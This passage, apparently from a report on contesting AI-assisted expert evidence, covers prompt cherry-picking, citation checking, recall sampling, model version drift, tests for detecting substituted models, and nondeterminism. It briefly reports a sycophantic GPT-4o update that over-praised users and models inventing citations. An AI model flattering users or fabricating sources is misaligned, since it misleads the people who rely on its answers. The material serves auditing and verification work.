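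Real attempts are rarely independent, which helps the opponent a little. In the labelling study, each of the seven best models found a false difference about 27% of the time. Each had at least five prompts, for a total of at least 35 setups. If these had been independent, at least one would have produced a false positive in more than 99.99% of cases. The actual figure was 69.7%, about what four independent attempts would give (1 − 0.73⁴ ≈ 0.72). The setups tended to fail on the same hypotheses, so for some hypotheses even trying every setup would not have produced a false positive.

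AI companies have used the same kind of selection on a public leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and published only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The expected value of the best of several noisy scores is higher than that of any one of them:

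E[max(score₁, …, scoreₙ)] > E[scoreᵢ], for versions of equal expected skill.

To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 versions raised the score by about 50 points. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

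LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. By its own estimate, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrank towards zero as new votes came in. It added that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

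LMArena seems right about the size of the effect, at least when the versions are nearly the same. But its point about the margins of error does not refute the criticism, because random noise lets a company benefit from picking the best score. The dispute over fairness is harder to settle. LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all companies may test multiple versions, which suggests that the published policy had not made this clear.

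The operator also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. New votes help correct lucky scores, and the leaderboard gets them automatically, but an expert's answer gets no new test unless somebody runs one. The label does not show the number of attempts, and a company that tests only 10 models avoids it. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.

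### Four ways to expose selection

Authors could keep a full session log, declare how many attempts they made, or register a plan in advance. An opponent could also run a set of alternative prompts. The table shows what each can reveal, and what happens if the author does some of the work in a secret second account.

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Effect of a second account |
|---|---|---|
| Full session log | Leading prompts, abandoned wordings and discarded answers | The author experiments there and pastes the best prompt into the logged account |
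| Declared number of attempts | How much selection to allow for | The author leaves those attempts out of the count |
| Plan registered in advance | Changes to the prompt, model or rules after registration | The author finds a favourable setup there first, then registers it |
| Alternative prompts run by the opponent | A result that depends on the wording or on the author's stated view | None on the test itself, but the number of hidden attempts stays unknown |

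A full log reveals the most when it includes every attempt, as the "0% at fault" prompt in the Houston case shows. If a log starts with a long, polished prompt that immediately gets the desired answer, earlier attempts may be missing. That is only a reason to ask questions, since careful people also draft prompts in a word processor.

Declaring the number of attempts takes little effort and lets the opponent use the formula above, but the declaration must define an attempt. Regenerating an answer should count, and so should asking a different model. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, wants researchers to declare how many versions of a prompt they explored and which models they tested. Vaccaro notes that trying 15 versions is not necessarily misconduct, because developing a prompt is often part of designing an experiment. But Thomas and colleagues point out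 that checklists have had limited success because they rely on self-reporting. A sworn declaration is better, especially if it must list every account used, including personal accounts and those of assistants. A second account might belong to a consulting expert, from whom an American opponent normally cannot obtain evidence.

Registration means depositing a dated plan before running the analysis. Vaccaro's template calls for the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt including system messages, and the rules for discarding answers. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question and other choices, the results ranged from a reverse effect to a stronger anchoring effect than people usually show. Some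 of that variation came from using five different questions, but a researcher could have defended any of the combinations.

An author can still search for a favourable result first and register the plan afterwards. Vaccaro relies on the declared history of pilot tests to discourage this, but concedes that dishonest researchers can lie. Thomas and colleagues' solution is cleverer. The author registers the plan, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, which could not have been tested earlier, even from a second account, because it did not exist yet.

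One study tested whether false effects carry over from one model to the next, using 20 models and 11 setups on two tasks in which any effect had to be false. One task was to find AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, and the other was to identify which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. A setup that produced a false effect on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. In the study's own registered experiment, six of the seven false effects disappeared on the next model.

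In their published figures for the diary task, a false effect carried over to the next model about 27% of the time, but about 24% of all valid results showed one, so the author's selection had gained almost nothing. Many of these effects were probably luck, since the threshold was only 53 out of 100, which coin tosses would reach about 31% of the time. In the review task, the figures were 26% and about 12%, so some setups did seem to push different models in the same direction. The method seems to work very well against lucky results, but may work less well against a prompt that would steer almost any model.

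The median wait for a new model was about 10 days, which most lawsuits could accommodate. The remaining loophole is to register many plans privately and reveal only the one that works. Thomas and colleagues say that one registry blocks near-duplicates and another makes plans public after a delay, but someone might get around the block by opening a second account and rewording the plan. In a lawsuit, the expert could instead send the plan to the opponent the day it is registered, before anyone knows the result.

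Having the opponent run alternative prompts is the check that depends least on the author's honesty, but it requires everything that a rerun does. Replacing words with synonyms often misses the problem, because every version keeps the author's slant. The opponent should also remove any stated view, ask the question on behalf of the other side, switch the order of the options and turn memory off. As with tests of forensic software, the opponent should list the prompts before running them and report every result.

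If 20 fair alternative prompts all produce the expert's conclusion, at least 86% of similar prompts probably would too (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). In that case the expert had little to gain from hidden attempts, and the opponent would do better to look for a fault in the documents or the model. If only two of the 20 produce it, the opponent has a good argument for seeing the full log and for questioning the expert under oath about other accounts.

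## Source material: what the model was given and what was left out

If an expert runs twenty fairly worded prompts on the same incomplete set of documents, all twenty can produce the expert's conclusion and the conclusion can still be wrong. To find this fault, an opponent needs to know which documents the expert gave the model and which the expert left out.

### What to save for each kind of input

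When a user uploads a file, the record must identify the exact version, since a name like "contract_final.pdf" may refer to several. It should also include the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes at all. Many products handle long files with retrieval-augmented generation, in which they cut the file into passages, search for the ones that best match the question and give the model only those. If the search misses an exception on page 40 of a contract, the model cannot take the exception into account, and nobody could tell from the saved contract alone that the model never received it.

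Programs also cut sources short. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether web pages cited by other models were on topic. Their program gave the model at most 5,000 characters of each page (perhaps 800 words). The paper states this limit, but a user of an ordinary chatbot may never learn of such a limit.

| Input | What to save | What an opponent could miss without it |
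|---|---|---|
| Uploaded file | The exact version and its hash | A difference between that version and the current one |
| Retrieved passages | The text of each passage, its place in the source, and the search that found it | A clause that the model never received |
| Web page | A copy of the page, with its address and the time of the visit | A later edit |
| Database query | The query, the date and every row it returned | A filter that removed inconvenient rows |
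| Tool result | The full input and output, including error messages, and the tool's version | A failed calculation that the model ignored |

The record needs to include the rows a database query returned, because the same query may return different rows next month. It also needs to include the query, because a search for "closed complaints" leaves out the open ones, and a reader could not tell that from the results alone.

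### Why a link is weaker than a stored copy

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems supplied with their answers to research questions. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. The researchers looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and classed it as invented if the archive had no copy. Links classed as invented made up 3% to 13% of all links. The other dead links had once led to real pages. These accounted for about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent, whereas all the dead links from four of the company's simpler search models were classed as invented.

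The archive has gaps, so a real page that it never copied would count as invented. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but this error would make them too high. An honest author could also be wrongly suspected if her source has vanished and no archive copied it, because her dead link would look the same as an invented one. She would need a saved copy to show that the source existed.

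A working link has a different weakness, which is that it leads to today's version of the page. A stored copy preserves the earlier text, and a hash recorded at the time lets anyone confirm that the copy has not changed since. It can't show that the page really looked like that, because the author could have edited the copy before computing the hash. This is a good reason to keep the link as well, since the opponent may find an independent copy of the page under the same address. (Even a bare link is more than Cybercheck offered, since its developer kept no record of where its data came from.)

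Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for testing their own links, and the share of dead links fell below 1%. This would help readers, but a model that replaces a dead link may cite a page it found only after writing the claim, which therefore played no part in the answer. Someone contesting the answer would need the original citation to notice the substitution.

### How a citation can fail

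A useful citation links the exact wording of a claim to a specific passage in a saved source, by page or character position. The opponent can then check that the source exists, that the passage supports the claim, and that the surrounding text doesn't change the passage's meaning. Some products can create these links automatically. Onweller and colleagues mention an Anthropic feature that returns the position of the supporting text in the source document.

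*Kohls v. Ellison*, a January 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, contains examples of a missing source and of missing context. The plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, defended the law with declarations from two academics, Jeff Hancock of Stanford and Jevin West of the University of Washington.

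Hancock drafted his declaration with GPT-4o, and it cited two non-existent articles and named the wrong authors for a third. He explained, according to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), that he had typed "[cite]" in his prompts as a reminder to add references later, and the model filled the gaps with invented ones. One of the missing references was to an article of his own. Judge Laura Provinzino found the explanation plausible but excluded the declaration anyway, writing that his citation of fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that Hancock, who normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software, had not done so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. The plaintiffs still failed to get a preliminary injunction, even on appeal, though their challenge continues, according to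 The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

Hancock stood by his claims, and he may well be right, since a claim can be true even if its citation is invented. But an invented citation leaves the opponent with nothing to check. A saved prompt containing "[cite]" would support his account of an innocent mistake. If Hancock had attached a saved passage to every claim, he would have caught the error himself, because he could not have found a passage from an article that does not exist.

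A faulty citation does less damage when its link still leads to a real source. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, an expert used Claude to format her references and one came out false, but its link led to a real article. The court struck one paragraph of her declaration and kept the rest, although it thought less of her credibility. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) contrasts this outcome with the one in *Kohls*.

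Many citations lead to a real source that does not support the claim, a mistake people also make without AI. Route Fifty's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024) mentions a New York court that "tossed out an expert's declaration upon learning" that he had checked his arithmetic with Copilot. The decision, *Matter of Weber*, is real and on topic, but a reader has to open it to learn that Judge Schopf had already rejected the expert's figures on other grounds.

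Onweller and colleagues measured how often AI research tools make this kind of error. They had 14 models write reports with links, fetched the cited pages, and had another model compare each claim with its page. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic. The pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

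The true rate of support is probably somewhat higher. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to cover. They also counted uncertain cases as failures. The judge was a language model, calibrated on 50 to 100 of its decisions.

The finding about longer searches is more useful to an opponent. With a limit of two tool calls, about 80% of claims from both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had support. With a limit of 150, the figure fell to 17% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Some of the drop may be because more sentences share one citation in longer reports. Still, readers are likely to trust a report with a hundred working links more than they should. Newer models may or may not have the same problem.

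The hardest error to catch is the use of a passage that supports a claim only when read out of context. The plaintiffs in *Kohls*, who had exposed Hancock's citations, argued that West's 2020 book on misinformation had dismissed regulating it, quoting a line that such regulation "runs afoul of the First Amendment". Provinzino found that later in the same paragraph West and his co-author had written that the need for an informed public "could justify governmental regulation of social media". The quoted words are in the book, so a check that compares the claim only with the quoted passage would find nothing wrong. An AI product that retrieves isolated passages can produce the same error even if nobody chose the quotation to mislead. The record therefore needs to include the whole source, or at least the pages around each passage.

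### Kosmos and its audited reports

A scientist gives Kosmos, an AI research system made by Edison Scientific, a dataset and a goal. The system then runs for up to 12 hours, writing code to analyse the data and searching the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Each statement in the system's reports links to a paper or to a Jupyter notebook, a file that holds code together with its results. Someone who disputes a statement backed by a notebook can change the calculation and run it again, if they have the data.

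Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. The published percentages imply that 47 of 55 statements from data analysis were judged accurate (85.5%), as were 23 of 28 from the literature (82.1%), but only 11 of 19 that interpreted or combined results (57.9%). Because that last group is small, its true rate could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The gap is still believable, since interpretations are the hardest statements to tie to any one source, and they are also the ones an opponent is most likely to dispute.

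The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They ran their own analyses and literature searches, which is a good way to test whether a statement is true, but does not test whether the cited code or paper supports it. If a statement was accurate but its notebook showed something else, the audit would not have detected the mismatch.

The links also cover only part of the work. A run launches about 200 analyses and literature searches. A typical report describes three or four discoveries, each drawing on eight or nine of these, so the links lead to at most 36 of them. The others may have found nothing useful, or some may have contradicted the report's conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for three of their seven discoveries gave different results depending on data preparation, but they do not show those results. An opponent could follow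 every link in the finished report without learning of them.

### Estimating what the software missed

Checking citations cannot find a source the author never cited. Hancock, for example, also used GPT-4o to survey the academic literature, and even an error-free reference list would not have shown which studies the survey missed.

Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to sort documents for a lawsuit, and they have a test for it. They need one, because people are poor judges of what they have missed. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers searched a large collection by keyword and believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. They had found about 20%. (Several of the article's authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software.)

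The test estimates recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Suppose an expert has a collection of 100,000 documents and a model selects 2,000 of them. The expert reads all 2,000 and finds that 1,600 are relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents the model missed, someone draws 1,500 at random from the 98,000 discards and reads those too. Six turn out to be relevant. Then

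share of discards that are relevant = 6 / 1,500 = 0.4%

relevant documents missed ≈ 0.004 × 98,000 = 392

recall ≈ 1,600 / (1,600 + 392) ≈ 80%.

The first figure, an error rate of 0.4%, is the share of the discard pile that was relevant. The pile is so large that this share amounts to a fifth of everything relevant. People often misread the figure as meaning that the search was 99.6% complete.

The estimate is also much less exact than it looks, because it depends on six documents. A standard 95% range for the number of missed documents runs from about 144 to 851, which puts recall between 65% and 92%. A larger sample narrows the range. The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* suggests sampling 6,000 discards by default when documents were sorted by keyword. If a sample of that size contained 24 relevant documents, the estimate would still be 392,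 but the range for recall would shrink to roughly 73% to 86%. Even if a sample of 1,500 contained no relevant documents, nearly 200 could still have been missed.

The calculation also assumes that the expert judged the 2,000 selected documents correctly. ACEDS warns that sampling only the discards can make recall look too high, and recommends also sampling the documents people have already reviewed. If the expert had wrongly rejected 50 of the 400 selected documents she considered irrelevant, recall would drop from about 80% to 78%.

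A more serious limitation is that recall counts every document equally. Suppose 1,600 of the relevant documents support the expert and 392 contradict her, and the model selected all of the first group and none of the second. Recall would still be 80%, which many lawyers would accept. The Future Society/IEEE guidelines therefore call for assessing how important and distinctive the missed documents are. In this example, all six relevant documents in the sample would contradict the expert and none of the 1,600 she used would, which would be strong evidence of a one-sided selection.

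### When a sample can replace the prompts

To run this test, an opponent needs the whole collection and a list of the documents the model selected. The remaining documents are the discards. The opponent also needs the selection rule, which is what the expert told the model to look for. Without it, nobody can tell whether the model rejected a document about flooding by mistake or because it fell outside a search for "sea level". Both sides should agree on what counts as relevant before anyone reads the sample, and the readers should not know which documents the model rejected. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend this blind reading, followed by a second look at any disagreements.

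They also argue that a party can defend its search, whatever technology it used, by measuring how well the search worked, and that it may be able to keep the wording of its prompts private. This seems a fair exchange if the only question is whether the search was complete. Testing a sample measures completeness directly, whereas an opponent reading the prompts would have to guess how the model had applied them. Shell, which already has the collection in the Connecticut case, could run such a test with a plain description of the search and a list of the selected documents.

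But the opponent should draw the sample, or at least see the documents in it. Ahmadia and colleagues advise a team that fails its own test to improve the prompt and test again. This is sensible, but it also lets the team report only the tests it passed. They recommend recording the failed attempts, and an opponent should ask for those records.

A sample can't show whether the 392 documents were missed because the model was weak or because the prompt was deliberately narrow, so an opponent who alleges steering still needs the prompts. Sampling is also a poor way to find one decisive memo. A sample of 1,500 has about a 1.5% chance of including a single memo among the 98,000 discards, so the opponent would do better to search for it by name, date or subject. If somebody left the memo out before the model received the collection, it won't be among the discards.

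Research on the open web is harder still to check, because there is no fixed collection to sample. The closest record of what was left out is the list of search results the tool received and the pages it opened but did not cite. If the author saves both, along with the search terms, an opponent can often read all of this material, then run new searches for sources the tool never found.

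## Model versions and what a rerun can prove

To rerun AI-assisted reasoning, an opponent needs the model that produced it as well as the prompts, files and search results. The record often gives only a product name, such as ChatGPT or GPT-4o, and the model behind that name may have changed or been withdrawn by the time anyone tries to repeat the work. Even the same model can give different text for the same input, so the opponent also has to decide which differences matter.

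### Why a name does not identify a model

An API often accepts two kinds of model name. A dated name such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one snapshot, while an undated name such as gpt-5-mini is an alias for whichever snapshot the company chooses. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks where the alias will point after the dated snapshot shuts down. OpenAI's current schedule shuts down both names on December 11, 2026, so this alias should stop working. If a company moves an alias to a new snapshot, records that contain only the alias won't show the change.

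People who use the ChatGPT website normally choose a product name, not an exact model version. In late April 2025, OpenAI changed the model behind the name "GPT-4o" there and then changed it back. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the dates.

| Date | What a ChatGPT user who chose GPT-4o could get |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The earlier version |
| April 24–25 | Either version, as the update spread |
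| April 25 to late on April 27 | The new version, which was noticeably more sycophantic |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| April 28 to about April 29 | Either version, as OpenAI reversed the update |
| From about April 29 | The earlier version |

Suppose an expert pasted her draft into ChatGPT on Saturday, April 26 and asked whether her reasoning was sound. She may have received more praise than the draft deserved. An opponent who asked the same question a week later would have used the earlier version and might have received less praise, though both records would show "GPT-4o". The date explains the difference, but only because OpenAI published an account of that week. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. It did not announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but it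 has since promised to announce even subtle changes. For April 24 or 28, even the exact time would not establish which version someone used, because two people could have had different versions at the same moment.

Dated snapshots on an API seem steadier, at least when the model's developer runs them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Some providers return the logarithm of the model's probability for each likely token, and a lasting shift in these values suggests that something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed small ones.

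Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, and each can alter its own copy or the software around it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers to confirm the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

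A provider can also keep a name and replace the model entirely. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. The company recorded the switch in its public changelog, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected it from outside. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. They also describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. During that time, a user who recorded the right model name could still have saved an answer that the model would not normally give.

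Researchers who buy access from a reseller may not know which model they used. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often to people in countries where the developers do not sell them. The services' addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service, while the models sold under that name by the three resellers tested scored about 37%.

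Zhang and colleagues also compared answers from 24 of the resellers' endpoints with the characteristic answers of known models, and 11 endpoints failed the check. They note that a match supports a model's identity but does not prove it. Still, anyone contesting one of the 187 papers has good reason to ask for the address its authors sent their requests to, as well as the model name.

### When the model closes

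Providers retire most commercial models within a few years, and some much sooner. OpenAI will retire its GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on December 11, 2026, and its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on January 14, 2027. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, though it announced the GPT-4o retirements only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. It retired the September 29, 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months, on November 30, 2026, and requests to that snapshot now return an error.

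A lawsuit can easily last longer than that. In the Connecticut case, the expert's team used GPT-4o before May 2025, and the two sides were still fighting over the prompts more than a year later. If Shell gets the prompts after January 14, 2027, the matching snapshot may no longer be available through OpenAI's own API. But the team used Microsoft's Azure, and cloud companies sometimes set their own retirement schedules, as Amazon and Google do for some Claude models. OpenAI also says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. Shell could ask about that, but probably only before the shutdown.

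Prompts can disappear the same way. OpenAI let developers store reusable prompts on its servers, then set November 30, 2026 as the feature's shutdown date and told them to move the text into their own code. An author who had saved only a reference to the stored prompt could lose both the prompt and the model within six weeks.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It does not promise that people outside the company will be able to use them, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, but it hopes to make some available again eventually.

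Because of the promise, an opponent could in principle have a retired Claude model run again if Anthropic agreed or a court ordered it. This would be a lot to ask of a company with no part in the dispute, and the weights alone might not reproduce the old service, since its software and system prompt may also have changed. An open-weight model avoids most of these problems. The author can save the model file with its hash, and an opponent with suitable hardware can run the same file years later.

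### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Asking a model to identify itself is an unreliable way to check which model a service runs. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. Statistical tests instead compare a service's answers with answers known to come from the claimed model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed an early version that treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each. The test then counts how many positions in a pair of answers contain the same token. If A is the average overlap between two answers from the trusted copy, B the average between two from the service, and C the average between one from each, the distance between the two sources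 is

D = A + B − 2C.

If two answers from the same source match in 30% of positions on average, but answers from different sources match in only 20% (C), then D = 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. If both sources run the same model in the same way, C should also be about 30%, and D should be close to zero. To see how large D can get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate D. If the original D is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, that suggests the sources differ.

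In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected that share of altered models. The alterations included compressing the weights to save memory, a common way to cut costs. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The result does not mean that all 11 endpoints ran a different model, because compression or a badly implemented setting can also cause a difference. But one provider's version of a Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers tested, whose endpoints all passed.)

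A provider can defeat the test by substituting a compressed version of the model for only some of the answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that when 20% of the answers came from the compressed version and the rest from the original, the test flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test usually missed the substitution even when every answer came from the compressed version. Comparing log probabilities worked better, but many providers don't return them, and the auditor needs the weights of the claimed model.

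Honest providers cause a different difficulty, because they run the same model with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, found that when an auditor sets the threshold high enough to tolerate all of this, the test by Gao and colleagues detects none of the services that substitute another model in 10% of answers. The company's own test looks at each answer separately and calculates

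z = (how surprising the answer is to the claimed model − how surprising its own answers usually are) / standard deviation.

The test first adjusts the assumed temperature so that the batch's scores center on about zero, because honest differences in settings tend to shift every answer together. Then it counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests, it caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged no honest provider more than 6.9% of the time.

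In one of the three weaker results, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run by its own developer with default settings. The test never detected 10% substitution in that case, and it detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. This matters because an opponent will often want to know whether an author used this month's release or the last one, and that seems to be the hardest difference to detect. The test also requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

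Earlier messages in a conversation can make all these tests give wrong results. Tian found that when a substitute model takes over midway, it imitates the style of the messages before it. A classifier recognised DeepSeek's answers as not Claude's 97% of the time, but only 72% of the time after such a handover. Earlier messages can also change the genuine model's answers enough for a test to reject it. Google's Gemma, asked for a random digit, gave 3 in 94% of cases in a new conversation but 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. The test by Gao and colleagues rejected the genuine model in 55–100% of trials for each of nine models when the reference answers came from new conversations.

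Tian proposes sending the same conversation history to the official model several times and ranking the suspect answer among the replies by how closely each resembles the claimed model's usual writing. With four reference replies, a genuine answer has a one-in-five chance of ranking last, and a (1/5)⁴ chance, or about 0.2%, of doing so four turns in a row. The full test, which combines the exact ranks, detected 81% of substitutions after four turns and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. An opponent rerunning an expert's question should also send the full history several times. Pasting only the final question into a new chat omits the history that shaped the original answer, and the result may differ for that reason alone.

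All these tests examine the service as it is today, but an opponent usually needs to know what it was running on the day of the disputed answer. Independent monitoring could partly help, since someone who had polled the same endpoint every hour throughout 2025 could say whether it had changed between the original run and the rerun. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that such monitoring costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint with the log-probability method, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI services, returned log probabilities.

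### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Temperature zero removes chance from the choice of token, but the scores behind that choice still vary slightly from one request to the next.

The variation begins with rounding. A model calculates each score by adding many numbers, and the computer keeps a limited number of digits at each step. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Another token with a score of 1.00 would tie with this one in the first case and rank below it in the second.

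The order of addition changes mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *11th September 2025*. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may divide up the sums differently for a batch of four than for a batch of forty, so an expert's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. A common explanation was that a chip does thousands of calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is not the main cause, because a typical run of a language model contains almost no steps that depend on which calculation finishes first.

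Different chips and software versions add further variation. Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models on their own machines and through several API services, with randomness switched off. Over 100 prompts, the services' answers never exactly matched the local ones.

Most of these tiny shifts don't change the output, because the leading token is usually well ahead. When two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can change which one ranks first, and with it the rest of the answer, so answers to close questions are the least stable. The new token may be a harmless synonym or a "not" that reverses the meaning.

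Thinking Machines Lab showed that software can remove the variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs before this fix and only one afterwards. Morph, which sells a model for editing code, estimates that full determinism adds about 34% overhead, which helps explain why a provider with millions of users might not provide it.

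Few providers seem to have adopted such a fix by early 2026. In the study that detected Together AI's switch, Chauvin and colleagues also sent up to 2,000 very short prompts, three times each, to 131 endpoints at temperature zero. At 78% of the endpoints, at least one prompt got replies that began with different words. Most of the endpoints tested were inexpensive, so the figure may not apply to the most expensive models. The other 22% may not be deterministic either, because Chauvin and colleagues compared only the first word of each reply.

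Some users can no longer set the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, and its newer models had already rejected any value other than the default. An opponent who challenges a Claude answer must therefore expect some randomness and will learn very little from a single rerun.

### What counts as the same result

Suppose an expert reports that a model read a contract clause and found it ambiguous. A rerun might reproduce the answer word for word, or only the finding of ambiguity. A series of reruns might also show how often the model makes that finding.

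If a rerun reproduces a long answer exactly, that is good evidence that the recorded prompt and model can produce it, since two runs are unlikely to agree on 500 words by accident. A different answer is little evidence against the record, as the 80 outputs from one prompt show.

Comparing conclusions is more useful, but someone has to decide what counts as the same conclusion. Two answers might both call the clause ambiguous, one because a word has two meanings and the other because the clause conflicts with a later one. As with a sample of discarded documents, the two sides should settle such questions first and then have someone sort the answers blind.

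Comparing how often a conclusion appears takes the most runs. If the expert got "ambiguous" in nine of ten runs and the opponent got it in six of ten, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if nothing had changed. With 90 of 100 against 60 of 100, it would very rarely arise by chance.

Sometimes the original conclusion never reappears. If the model gives it with probability p on each run, the probability that n independent runs all fail to give it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

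p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 reruns this is about 4.9%. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/n) when every rerun succeeds.

| Reruns | Highest plausible rate if none gives the conclusion | Lowest plausible rate if all do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

The first row shows why any argument based on one rerun deserves distrust, whichever side makes it. The other rows assume that the runs are independent, but they aren't always. Gao and colleagues mention that Fireworks AI disclosed semantic caching, which stores an answer and reuses it for similar prompts. Sixty reruns on such a service could be sixty copies of one answer. Varying the prompt's wording slightly would at least make this reuse visible, and spreading the runs over several days would help vary the server load.

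### Reading a failed rerun

Sixty reruns that fail to reproduce an answer do not prove that the expert invented it. An honest expert who asked the model once can get an answer that appears one time in thirty. An expert who asked 20 times and kept the best answer would have about a 63% chance of seeing, at least once, an answer that appears 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.951²⁰ ≈ 0.63). Failing to disclose that selection is a serious fault, but a different one from fabrication.

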